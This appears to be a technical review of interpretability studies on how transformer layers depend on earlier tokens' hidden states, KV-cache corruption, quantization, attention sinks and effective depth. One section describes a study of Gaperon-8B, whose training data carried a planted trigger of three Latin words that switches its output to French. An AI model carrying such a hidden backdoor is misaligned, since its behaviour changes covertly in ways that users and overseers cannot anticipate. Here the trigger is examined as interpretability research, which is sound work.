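This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and different sums. Models also differ in how much reading they need. For sums of two numbers, the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B needed seven or eight layers of it, and even then they solved under two thirds of the additions they could normally solve. When Mamidanna and colleagues put the numbers into short stories or Python programs, the restricted Llama-3-8B solved 2% or less of what the full model could. This failure may come from the restrictions on its first 15 layers, which removed the particular content of the prompt. It therefore doesn't show that the upper layers need to reread a story.

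Noise was harmless in the last three layers, although it destroys both the first token and the digits, so those layers need neither. Skipping attention in the same layers still reduced Llemma-7B to guessing on sums. Neither the loss of the first token nor the idea that every token matters in a sum can explain the failure in these layers. Skipping attention also removes the current token's own value vector, which noise leaves in place. The model may depend on that vector, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

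### Passages and news articles

In SQuAD, the model is given a paragraph and a question and has to answer with a phrase from the paragraph. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 1,000 questions and again counted exact matches. A model can learn the capital of Italy during training, but it has to get a SQuAD answer from the history, so we might expect the upper layers to depend more on the history in this task.

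Yi-6B tolerated freezing from layer 25, ten layers later than on capitals. For Mistral-7B, the paper's text gives layer 30, but a figure caption describes the model as not resilient to any of the manipulations. In practice the two are nearly equivalent, because freezing at layer 30 is the mildest version of the test. Only layer 32 gets an outdated history, and only by one layer.

Llama2-7B was much more robust. It recovered from freezing at layer 20 according to the text and layer 18 according to the caption, from noise at layers 25 to 27, and from skipped attention at layer 27. The discrepancy between the text and the caption doesn't affect the comparison with the other models.

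With noise, Yi-6B and Mistral-7B had a critical layer but no recovery layer. They stayed at chance until somewhere between layers 15 and 23 and then improved sharply, but never quite reached their normal scores. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't say how close to the top layer they tested. If they tested up to layer 31, attention to noise in a single layer was enough to lower these models' scores.

Llama2-7B even scored above its baseline on SQuAD when the damage began at a high enough layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't explain this. It could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for a score near 50% on 1,000 questions is about three points either way, and they mention neither error bars nor repeated draws of the noise. Exact-match scoring may also contribute. If the damage makes a model stop after "Rome" instead of writing "Rome, Italy", its score goes up even though the answer is no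 more accurate.

The same uncertainty applies to claims that a model matches its baseline. A score of 90% on the 194 capitals has an interval of about four points either way, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. Both intervals treat the two runs as separate samples, although the damaged and undamaged models answered the same questions. The paper doesn't report a question-by-question comparison, which would be more precise.

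Summarization is the only task with long outputs, and the only one on which noise did lasting damage to all three models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 100 articles and averaged two scores, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. With freezing from layer 20, Llama2-7B matched or slightly exceeded its baseline, and the other two models came close to theirs. With noise or skipped attention, all three scored below their baselines, whichever layer the damage began at.

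The damage can cause errors at many more points in a summary than in a short answer like "Rome", and an early wrong word becomes part of the text that the model continues from. A summary also has to draw on many parts of an article, and the last token may not hold all of that information by layer 22. The scores can't separate these two causes. They also measure quality only roughly, because a summary with one wrong name shares nearly all its words with a correct one.

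The recovery layer depends on both the model and the task. Mistral-7B recovered from freezing at about layer 15 on capitals, but on SQuAD it recovered at layer 30, if at all. Llama2-7B, which has the same number of layers, recovered at least ten layers earlier than Mistral-7B on the same SQuAD questions.

### The two-phase hypothesis

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take their results as a hint that these models work in two phases. In the lower layers, the model gathers information from earlier tokens into the current token's state. In the upper layers, it mostly processes that information, which they call consolidating, and the states of earlier tokens matter much less.

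The capitals results fit this best. Noise, swapping and skipping attention are quite different operations, but they all stop having much effect at around layers 20 to 25. Freezing stops mattering earlier, which suggests a finer division than the paper's. Up to about layer 15, the earlier tokens are still building states that the last token will need. For the next several layers, those states could stop updating, but the last token still needs to attend to them. Above that, the last token mostly doesn't need the earlier tokens.

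Outside capitals, the case for a second phase depends heavily on the type of replacement. Freezing was harmless by layer 25 in eight of the eleven combinations of model and task, counting the two sets of sums separately. Noise was harmless by about that layer in the three capitals tests, except with shuffled states in Yi-6B. It may also have been harmless by then for Llama2-7B on SQuAD. The paper's abstract describes the damage as often small to negligible when it falls in the top 30–50% of the layers. That is a fair description of freezing, but for noise it holds mostly in the capitals tests. The paper's discussion is more careful and acknowledges that noise generally causes a noticeable loss.

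Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also count the sharp rise above the critical layer as support, including on SQuAD, where two of the models never returned to their baselines under noise. This evidence is weaker, because a jump from chance shows that the last token has by then gathered enough information to answer some of the questions, but not that it has finished gathering. The remaining gap could mean that the upper layers still use information from the passage to answer the others.

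The failures under noise don't refute the hypothesis, however, because the unfamiliar vectors may have disrupted layers that didn't use the history's content. Swapping states would help settle this, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did so only on the capitals, where the noise results were already fairly clear. They could have replaced one digit's state with another's, or the answer phrase in a SQuAD passage with a different phrase. If a swap at layer 25 changed Llemma-7B's answer to match the new digit, the model would still be using the sum's digits from the history at that depth. If the answer stayed the same, the damage from noise at layer 25 would look more like disruption.

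The paper proposes skipping attention in the upper layers and no longer caching keys and values for them. But its results on sums and summaries suggest that neither should be done for all tasks in a model that has not been fine-tuned for it. Freezing is the safer way to improve efficiency, and *SwiftKV* (2024) uses the same operation to avoid most of the upper layers' work on the prompt. Oh and colleagues removed most of the prompt from the upper layers, but they fine-tuned their models to work without it.

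It is unclear how far the layer numbers apply to other models. The study tested only four models of nearly the same size, and three of its four tasks need only a short answer. Every model had 32 layers, so the study also can't show whether the boundary falls at a fixed fraction of the depth or after a fixed number of layers. If capitals take about 15 layers of processing in any model, freezing would be harmless from layer 15 of an 80-layer model too, and more than 80% of its layers could work with an outdated history. If the boundary is always about halfway up, freezing would be harmless only from layer 40.

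## Why does noise do more damage than a real but wrong state?

Noise disrupts how attention is divided among earlier tokens at every position at once. A state that the model computed for some other text usually preserves more of that division. This difference may explain some of the failures under noise that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found in the upper layers.

Deng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, damaging the KV cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B both with noise and with real but wrong states. Part of the gap they found probably comes from their set-up and a peculiarity of that model.

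### The same cosine, a different result

Each of the 200 test items is a short passage from SQuAD with a question about it. The model processes all but the last prompt token, the experimenters alter the cache, and the model then processes that last token and generates eight more. The model is scored correct if the answer appears anywhere in those eight tokens. With an untouched cache of the full passage, it gets 66.5% right. With the answer blanked out of the passage, it still gets 18.0%, because it can guess some answers from the remaining text. So a model that has lost the answer but can still read the passage should score about 18%, and a score near zero means it has lost more than the answer.

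In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues damaged the keys from the bottom layer up to a given layer and left the layers above exact. One version added random noise. The other replaced each key with the most similar of 6,000 keys that the model had produced for other passages. In both versions, they aimed for an average cosine of 0.82 with the true keys, which takes noise about 70% as long as the key.

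| Layers damaged, from the bottom | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: accuracy (%) | 66.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Real keys: accuracy (%) | 66.5 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 53.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Noise in the first layer alone cuts accuracy to 3%, even though the caches of the other 27 layers are exact. Real keys from other passages do no harm in up to six layers. (The scores above 66.5% could be luck, since 74.5% is only 16 more correct answers.) Beyond six layers, accuracy falls steadily, and it reaches zero when all 28 layers hold such keys. Deng and colleagues also replaced the keys in every layer of six other models, and none of those models scored above 1%.

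The comparison is weakest in layer 1, where the gap is widest. A key there depends only on the token and its position. The 6,000 stored keys come from dozens of passages, so they cover most common words, and the nearest real key for "the" is probably from another "the". The paper gives only the mean cosine. Real keys in layer 1 may have been much closer to the true ones than 0.82, while the noise there was not. That difference in distance could explain some of the gap.

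A second experiment matched the two cosines more closely. Deng and colleagues started from the cache of the blanked passage, which gives 18% accuracy, and added noise. At a cosine of 0.9999, the noise had no effect. At 0.999, accuracy fell to 12%, and at 0.995, to 0.5%. When they instead replaced this cache with the one the model computes for the full passage, the cosine was 0.9949 and accuracy rose to 44.5%.

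The reported 89-fold gap is misleading because the real cache contains the answer and noise can't supply one. Comparing 0.5% with 18% is more informative. After noise displaced the states this far, the model could hardly use the passage it still had, whereas it could still read a real cache at the same cosine. Noise also changes every key, while filling in a blank changes the states at the blank and at later tokens that depend on it, and probably leaves many of the others almost unchanged.

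### Competition between keys

Deng and colleagues attribute the damage to the softmax. Suppose a passage mentions Rome and Milan, and a head at the end of the question about Italy's capital gives "Rome" a score of 4.0 and "Milan" a score of 3.0. Ignoring all other tokens, the weights are

$$\frac{e^{4.0}}{e^{4.0}+e^{3.0}} = 0.73, \qquad \frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{4.0}+e^{3.0}} = 0.27$$

If noise in the keys lowers the first score to 3.2 and raises the second to 3.8, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. The head then takes most of its information from "Milan", even if both value vectors are intact. If both scores rose by 0.8 instead, the weights would stay at 0.73 and 0.27, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

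This is why the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An error $e$ in a key shifts its score by $q\cdot e/\sqrt{d}$. As Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlagRot*, point out, an error at right angles to the query changes nothing, and an offset that all keys share cancels in the softmax. Independent noise gives each key a different shift, so the shifts don't cancel. If the noise is $r$ times as long as the key, the typical shift is

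$$\sigma = \frac{r\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}{d}$$

For 128-dimensional vectors, with a query of length 20 and keys of length 22, shifts of 0.8 are typical once $r$ reaches 0.23, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.97.

Noise does more damage in a long passage. Suppose "Rome" has a weight of 0.73 and 250 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.27. Noise with $\sigma = 2$ multiplies each token's exponentiated score by a random factor. Half of these factors are below 1, but a few are very large, so their average is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, about 7.4. The irrelevant tokens' total grows roughly sevenfold. "Rome" is a single token, and its score is as likely to fall as to rise. If that score stays the same, the weight of "Rome" drops to about 0.27. *AXELRAM* (Nishida, 2026) makes a similar point about compressed caches, where score errors that average to zero still inflate the weights after exponentiation.

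A real key from another passage can also cause the wrong token to get the most attention, which is presumably why using such keys in every layer breaks the model. But a real key still has whatever the model's keys have in common, and its score with a given query is likely to stay in the normal range.

### Keys and values

Values do not compete. The head averages them under weights that the keys have already set, so independent noise in the values partly cancels. If each value carries noise of size $s$, the average carries noise of size

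$$s\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i^2}$$

After averaging, the noise is 0.78$s$ with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and 0.1$s$ with a hundred equal weights. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token gets almost no benefit from averaging.

Deng and colleagues' comparison of damaged keys and values fits this at every level they tested, including the 5% mentioned earlier. Starting from the blanked passage, noise in 1% of the key coordinates lowered accuracy to 12.8%, while noise in 1% of the value coordinates left it at 19.8%. At 10%, accuracy was 1.3% for keys and 8.2% for values, and at 25% it was 0.7% and 2.8%.

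But damaging the same number of coordinates in the keys and the values does not displace them equally. With 1% of the key coordinates damaged, the cosine was 0.9949 and accuracy was 12.8%. With 25% of the value coordinates damaged, the cosine was higher, at 0.9982, but accuracy was only 2.8%, so the values look more fragile when damage is measured by cosine. Deng and colleagues take this as more evidence that cosine is a poor guide, which is fair, but it also limits their own claim to keys being more fragile per coordinate, since the order can reverse when damage is matched in another way. The difference per coordinate may be partly due to scale. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) reports that key matrices have much larger norms than value matrices in models of up to 70 billion parameters, so noise in proportion to a coordinate's usual size is larger in the keys.

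Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *KVFocus*, separate the two effects mathematically. They study a practical case of real but wrong states, in which a system processes a document once and reuses its cache after a different preceding text. For small errors $\delta k_j$ and $\delta v_j$ in the cache, the output $o$ of a head changes by about

$$\delta o \approx \sum_j \alpha_j\,\delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{q\cdot\delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\,(v_j - o)$$

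The left-hand sum is the effect of wrong values under the original attention weights, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changed weights. Token $j$ contributes nothing to the right-hand sum if its value equals the head's current output. Both sums contain $\alpha_j$, so a small error in a token that the head ignores does little harm.

Zhang and colleagues used only the left-hand sum to choose which tokens to recompute. Also counting the key errors changed answer quality by 0.001 on average on a set of questions for Mistral-7B. Key errors could still be harmful, because the two sums mostly pick out the same tokens (their rankings had a correlation of 0.81). This overlap does show that a real mismatch differs from the noise experiments, where key errors can appear without value errors.

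*RelayCaching* (Geng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found another difference in systems where one model writes a summary and a second model, reading it after a different prompt, reuses the first model's cache to save work. The reused keys stayed close to the correct ones in both direction and length, while the reused values kept their length but pointed in somewhat different directions. So real mismatches affect the values more than the keys, and errors in the values disturb the competition for attention less. Isotropic noise affects both equally.

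### How an error climbs through the layers

The damage to one head's output is only the start, because later layers build on it. Zhang and colleagues bound how far the error can spread. Write $\delta x^{\ell}$ for the error in the current token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $E^{\ell}$ for the size of the errors in the earlier tokens' keys and values at that layer. Then

$$\lVert\delta x^{\ell}\rVert \le \beta^{\ell}\,\lVert\delta x^{\ell-1}\rVert + \psi^{\ell}\,E^{\ell}$$

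In words, the error after a layer is at most the error that was already in the state, times one factor, plus the new error from the cache, times another. The factors $\beta^{\ell}$ and $\psi^{\ell}$ depend on how sensitive the layer is. Applying the formula to each layer in turn gives

$$\lVert\delta x^{L}\rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi^{\ell}E^{\ell}\prod_{b=\ell+1}^{L}\beta^{b}$$

An error from the cache can be multiplied by up to $\beta$ at each layer above the one where it enters, so an error at the top layer is not multiplied at all. If every $\beta$ were 1.1, an error from the first of 28 layers could grow thirteenfold, while one from layer 27 could grow by only a tenth. This upper limit depends on smoothness assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a guide to design, not a tight estimate.

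An error in the final state doesn't always change the answer. A model that picks its most probable token keeps the same choice if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.9 and "Milan" 0.1, their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so "Rome" still wins if every score moves by less than about 1.1.

The sum explains how noise in one layer's cache can ruin Qwen2.5-1.5B even though the models that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested tolerate noise in all their top layers on some tasks. A recovery experiment leaves layers 1 to k clean, so only the late terms of the sum remain. Deng and colleagues always damaged layer 1, which adds the term with the most factors. The current token's state then goes wrong at the start, and so do the queries computed from it in every layer above, so exact keys in those layers can't help much.

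Deng and colleagues reject the idea that errors accumulate with depth, because accuracy collapses at once instead of declining as they damage more layers. This rules out an account in which each damaged layer lowers accuracy a little more, but a single error from layer 1 could still grow as it passes through the 27 intact layers. They also measured how strongly attention responds to a displaced key and found that noise-like displacements had only about 1.5 times the effect of realistic ones. However, that test covered one attention step and used smaller displacements than the layer experiment.

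Deng and colleagues ran one small test on individual layers, apparently again with the answer blanked out. Destroying the cache of either of the first two layers gave 0%. Destroying that of layer 14 gave 15.5% and that of layer 27 gave 25.0%, both close to the 18% with an undamaged cache. As in the recovery studies, the model could do without the history in one upper layer but not in one of the lowest. The test covers only four layers with one random seed, and they don't rely on it.

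### Where real mismatches do their damage

Real but wrong states put their errors in different layers from noise. In the first layer a reused cache is exactly right once the system has corrected for position. Errors start with the first layer's attention output. For a token in a reused document, Zhang and colleagues show that this error is exactly

$$\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{missing}} - \mu_{\text{visible}})$$

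where $\alpha$ is the attention that the token would have paid to the missing earlier text, and the two $\mu$s are the weighted average values over the missing and the visible text. A token that would have given the missing text 10% of its attention therefore starts with an error of a tenth of the difference between the averages. Noise has no such limit.

Geng and colleagues measured the mismatch across the layers of Mistral-7B. The cosine similarity between reused and correct values was high in the lowest layers, fell to its minimum in the middle and partly recovered towards the top. When they put correct keys and values into different ranges of layers, the values of later tokens improved most if the range covered the middle. They found the same pattern in five other models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

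The effect on answers can be large. In one test, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B worked together on school maths problems. They solved 86.0% when the system recomputed everything and 40.3% when it reused the cache without repairs. Repairing only a middle range of about half the layers brought accuracy back to 85.9%.

This doesn't show that the middle layers are the most sensitive, because the damage from a layer depends on both how large its errors are and what the layers above do with them. In this setting, the lowest layers have almost no errors to pass on, whereas the noise experiment put large errors there. The top layers do contain errors, but leaving those in place did no measurable harm. That is good evidence that upper layers can work with a slightly wrong history, and it comes from a test without artificial vectors. However, the reused states were still mostly correct, so the result doesn't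 show that the top layers could do without them.

### Why compressed caches still work

Many systems compress the KV cache by rounding each number to a few bits. This changes the keys, but the models usually keep working. Deng and colleagues say this is because compression perturbs a cache the model itself produced, so the errors fall in directions that do not affect attention.

In their own pilot measurement, however, which covered only six cases, rounding errors changed the attention output slightly more than random noise of the same size did (0.153 against 0.129). A larger share of the rounding error also lay in directions that the queries read (45% against 35%). The actual error of 8-bit rounding was about a tenth of the size used in this comparison, so 8-bit compression probably works because the errors are small.

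Coarser rounding is a harder test. Nishida applied a random rotation to the cached vectors, which gives their coordinates a roughly normal distribution, and then rounded them to between two and four bits. The standard best rounding for a normal distribution leaves a cosine between the original and rounded vectors of about 0.995 at four bits and 0.94 at two. Noise at a cosine of 0.995 left Qwen2.5-1.5B with almost no correct answers, but rounding hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.98 by less than 0.01 on average at four bits and by 0.10 at two. Rounding errors after a random rotation should have no preferred direction, so it is hard to explain the small effect by saying that the errors fell in harmless directions. Llama-3.1-8B was predicting Wikipedia text, which is less sensitive to errors than Qwen2.5-1.5B's task of finding one phrase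 in a passage, but the difference in results is so large that Llama-3.1-8B probably does tolerate more error.

Qwen2.5-3B did much worse in the same study. Its perplexity of 8.29 rose by an average of 1.1 at four bits, and by as much as 58 at two bits with an unlucky rotation. Nishida links this to unusually long keys. Keys in the model's first layer have an average length of 172, compared with 22 in the other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

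*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) traces extreme keys in Qwen models to the key projection, which adds the same learned bias vector to every key. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one coordinate of this vector reaches 402 in absolute value. The paper also shows that the bias causes most of the accuracy loss from 4-bit rounding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen. The model averaged 63.3% on five benchmarks with an uncompressed cache and 7.5% with a 4-bit one. When the 4-bit method rounded the keys before adding the bias, the average was 61.6%.

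This offers a simpler explanation for the narrow tolerance that Deng and colleagues found. A constant shared by all keys largely cancels in the softmax (not completely, because the position encoding rotates it by a different angle at each position). But it makes the keys longer, and noise set to a given cosine grows with their length. With keys of length 172 and the same query of length 20, the formula above gives a typical shift of 0.8 at a cosine of 0.9996 instead of 0.97. That is within the range where Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail, between 0.9999 and 0.999. Long first-layer keys would also explain why noise in that layer is so destructive. The length of 172 comes from the 3-billion-parameter model and the query length is invented, so this explanation is only plausible. Running the noise test on Llama-3.1-8B would be a simple check.

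Keys can be uneven even in models without large biases. *Kitty* (2025) finds that the sizes of key coordinates vary considerably in Qwen3-8B, and that a small fraction of coordinates is especially sensitive to rounding. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) attributes uneven sensitivity to the query, which multiplies the error in each key coordinate and is much larger in some coordinates than in others. Sensitivity is more even across value coordinates.

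Shao and colleagues use this by storing each piece of a key in whichever of two ways disturbs the attention scores less. With a cache of 2.5 bits per number, this lowered the average KL divergence over twelve models from 0.0187 to 0.0124. Deng and colleagues are therefore right that some directions are much safer than others, but rounding errors do not automatically fall in the safe directions, and steering them there helps at very low precision.

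### The first token

Shao and colleagues also store the first four tokens and the latest 128 at full precision. By contrast, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz applied noise to the attention sink as well, and Deng and colleagues probably did too, since they mention no exemption for the first token.

According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a head adds little to the current token's state when it puts most of its weight on a sink, a token with a very small value vector. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and that token's value vector has a length of 0.1, the token contributes a vector of length 0.09. If noise replaces the token's hidden state, its value vector may have an ordinary length of, say, 1. If the weight stays the same, the head then adds a meaningless vector ten times as long. If the noise also spoils the key, the weight moves to other tokens, which contain noise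 as well. In both cases, a head that would have added little now disturbs the current token's state.

Other evidence suggests that losing the sink is serious. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that removing the marker that opens the text made the attention patterns in Gemma 7B much smoother. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that models which generate text from left to right fail without access to the sink because all later tokens rely on it. Mamidanna and colleagues saw Llama-3-8B fail at arithmetic without this access.

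The sink may also explain part of the advantage of real keys. The 6,000 stored keys in each layer should include first-token keys from many other passages. A sink attracts attention whatever its content, so these keys are probably similar to one another. The nearest one would therefore keep the sink working, while noise would not.

Nobody appears to have repeated the noise test leaving the first token intact and randomising only the others. In the closest experiment, Oh and colleagues' fine-tuned models did better when the upper layers could still attend to the first token, but that experiment masked the rest of the prompt instead of randomising it. Llemma-7B recovered from noise on one-digit sums only at layer 29. If it recovered at layer 20 with the first token intact, much of the damage between those layers would have come from disrupting the attention sink at the first token, not from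 losing the digits.

### Random vectors or ordinary words?

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the choice between noise and real states changes the conclusions. The experiments use Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model continue an English text in French. To find where the trigger acts, the researchers corrupted the embeddings of all nine tokens, then restored the original state of the last token at a single layer and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

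They did this once with Gaussian noise and once with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". Both methods led to the same conclusion, that the information about the trigger moves into the last token in the lower layers, stays there through the middle layers, and turns into a preference for French words in the last layer. When they restored the state at layer 7, 15 or 31, the two methods' results agreed to within about three percentage points.

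At layer 3, restoring the last token's state brought back 47% of the preference when the other trigger positions held ordinary words, but only 1% when they held noise. Kulumba and colleagues explain that attention in layers 4 to 7 still has to read those positions, and that ordinary words give it usable input while noise does not. In six of ten examples, noise also made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense instead of English.

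The test covers one behaviour in one model, and it corrupted the embeddings of nine tokens rather than the hidden states of all earlier tokens at an intermediate layer. It still suggests which parts of a noise curve to trust. The order of events and the results in the upper layers held up under both kinds of corruption, but noise exaggerated the damage at a depth where the model was still using information from the corrupted tokens. If recovery is defined as 40% of the original effect, it occurs at layer 3 with ordinary words and at a higher layer with noise.

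## Do larger and newer models show the same divide?

Larger models show a similar divide, and it moves up as the number of layers grows. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, what the upper half computes for earlier tokens has little effect on later ones. Most of the evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and added the OLMo 2 family for NeurIPS. They didn't add noise to the hidden states of earlier tokens or freeze them, so their results don't give a critical layer or a recovery layer to compare with those of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz.

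### Skipping a layer for earlier tokens only

The main test compares two runs on the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is the question about Italy, the model is Llama 3.1 70B, and the experimenter picks "capital", the fourth token, as the split point:

1. Run the prompt normally and record all hidden states.
2. Run it again, but skip layer 50 for "What", "is", "the" and "capital", so that layer 51 receives their states as layer 49 left them.
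3. Let "of", "Italy" and "?" go through every layer, including layer 50.
4. Compare what each layer above 50 adds to the states of "of", "Italy" and "?" in the two runs.

Write $c_n^{\ell} = x_n^{\ell} - x_n^{\ell-1}$ for what layer $\ell$ adds at token $n$ in the normal run, and $\bar{c}_n^{\ell}$ for what it adds after the skip. The relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert c_n^{\ell} - \bar{c}_n^{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert c_n^{\ell}\rVert}$$

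If layer 60 normally adds (3, 4) at "?" and adds (3, 3.5) after the skip, the change is 0.5/5, or 10%. Csordás and colleagues report the largest change over all later tokens and all prompts. They also measure the Euclidean distance between the output probabilities before and after the skip. If "Rome" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "Milan" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, that distance is 0.42.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the lower half had large effects on later tokens, while skipping one in the upper half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. (Layer 80 can't be one of them, because its output isn't used in the computation at later tokens.) Predictions at later tokens also changed much less when the skipped layer was in the upper half.

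The upper layers still matter for predicting the next token. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for all tokens, including the current one, skipping an upper-half layer affected the prediction about as much as skipping a lower-half one, but it hardly changed what the layers above it added. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the current token's prediction largely independently of one another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removes whole layers and concludes that the middle and deep ones are essential for reasoning and generation. That doesn't conflict with the test that skips layers only for earlier tokens, since removing a whole layer also removes it for the token producing the answer.

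The skip test is the closest to freezing, but it is much milder because it leaves out only one update to the earlier tokens, whereas freezing at layer 40 of an 80-layer model leaves out all 40 that follow. Suppose each missing update changes a later token's state by 2%. Forty such changes add up to 80% if they all point the same way and to about 13% if their directions are unrelated. Small effects from single skips therefore don't guarantee that freezing is harmless, and they don't show that the upper layers ignore earlier tokens. An upper layer can depend heavily on information that layer 20 stored at "Italy", which skipping layer 50 doesn't remove.

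Unless they say otherwise, Csordás and colleagues used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They used the maximum rather than the mean because a model might need some upper layers only rarely. A low maximum means that no later token changed much in any of the ten problems, but ten problems may be too few to reveal a rare use. A high maximum can come from a single token. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its upper layers seemed, judging by the maximum, to have become much more important for later tokens, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

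### Erasing one token's content

Csordás and colleagues used residual erasure, which replaces one token's hidden state with an average state, and recorded the largest resulting change in the probabilities at the answer tokens. Repeating this for every token and layer shows at which layers the answer still depends on each token.

In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and mattered little after that. This fits Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that a restricted Llama-3-8B read the numbers of a sum in only the 16th and 17th of its 32 layers. For a question that required two steps of factual reasoning, the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B was less clear, but the upper half of the model still showed no sign of using the question's tokens. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results. The Qwen 3 models depended on the tokens through more of their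 layers.

The timing matters because a transformer can use the result of one step only in a higher layer. To answer "(2 + 3) × 4 =", a model might add 2 and 3 first and read the 4 only when it multiplies. The 4 would then matter up to a higher layer than the 2. Csordás and colleagues found no such difference in Llama or Qwen models, and concluded that the models don't build later steps on the results of earlier ones.

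The erasure results don't fully support that conclusion. A model could copy all three numbers into the last token's state by layer 16, then add before multiplying in later layers. Erasing the 4 at layer 20 would then have no effect, even if the multiplication happened at layer 25. Erasure shows when the model stops depending on the 4 at its original position. That is relevant to how much the model depends on earlier tokens' hidden states, but it provides little evidence about the order of the calculation.

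Erasure is also a gentle test, because an average state is closer to attention's usual input than noise is. It changes only one token at a time, and other tokens may hold copies of that token's content. Single tokens could therefore stop mattering at a much earlier layer than the one where the model tolerates noise in the entire history. In the capitals experiments, models with 32 layers began to tolerate such noise only at layers 20 to 25. The erasure maps also cover only one arithmetic question and one two-step question for each model.

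To test difficulty more systematically, Csordás and colleagues turned the skip test into a "depth score", which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell}}$$

For a four-layer model whose layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0, and with equal effects it is 2.5. The experiment used 20 mathematics problems from each difficulty level of the MATH dataset, and 20 factual questions for each number of steps in the multi-step dataset MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps in any of the Llama or Qwen 3 models tested.

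### Attention and the logit lens

Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution falls sharply relative to the size of the hidden state it receives, and it rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention, as we would expect if the upper layers collect less from other tokens. Part of the decline occurs because the hidden state grows in magnitude as layers add to it, so a contribution of the same size makes up a smaller share. But that growth is gradual and doesn't explain a sudden drop. A small contribution can still determine whether the model answers "Rome" or "Milan", so its size doesn't show that the model could do without it.

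The direction of the outputs changes at the same depth. In most of the lower half, a layer's output points slightly against the current hidden state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the upper half, it points slightly along the hidden state and strengthens existing features. They warn that new features won't show up in this measure if the layer that adds them also erases or strengthens others.

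The logit lens gives a third sign of the divide. From about mid-depth, its prediction at each layer gets closer to the final one, with falling KL divergence and more overlap between the top five tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the current token's prediction therefore takes shape in the same layers that stop affecting later tokens. This is close to Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's two-phase hypothesis, although the methods are quite different.

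### A fraction of the depth or a number of layers?

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's models all had 32. For each pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's hidden states from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers.

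In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated most of the tests on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They placed the divide where layers switch from erasing to strengthening. The table gives that point as a percentage of the model's depth, measured on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. "Reasoning" means a version that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

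| Parameters | Layers | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 71% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 61% | 68% | 61% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 69% | 73% |

The base model's switch comes after about 17 layers in a 28-layer model and 47 in a 64-layer one, so it doesn't come after a fixed number of layers. The fraction of layers before the switch is roughly stable, or rises slightly with model size. Skipping layers for earlier tokens had similar results at every size, with much weaker effects when the skipped layers were in the upper half.

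The exact percentages are less reliable. On the same models, the logit lens usually puts the divide much higher, at 75% to 97% of the depth, depending on how one reads it, but it gives 7% for the smallest reasoning model on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The lens may also work poorly on Qwen 2.5. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) compared several model families in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* and found that answers became readable through the lens later in Qwen 2.5 than in the other families. For these models, a late change in the lens is therefore weak evidence that late layers read from earlier tokens.

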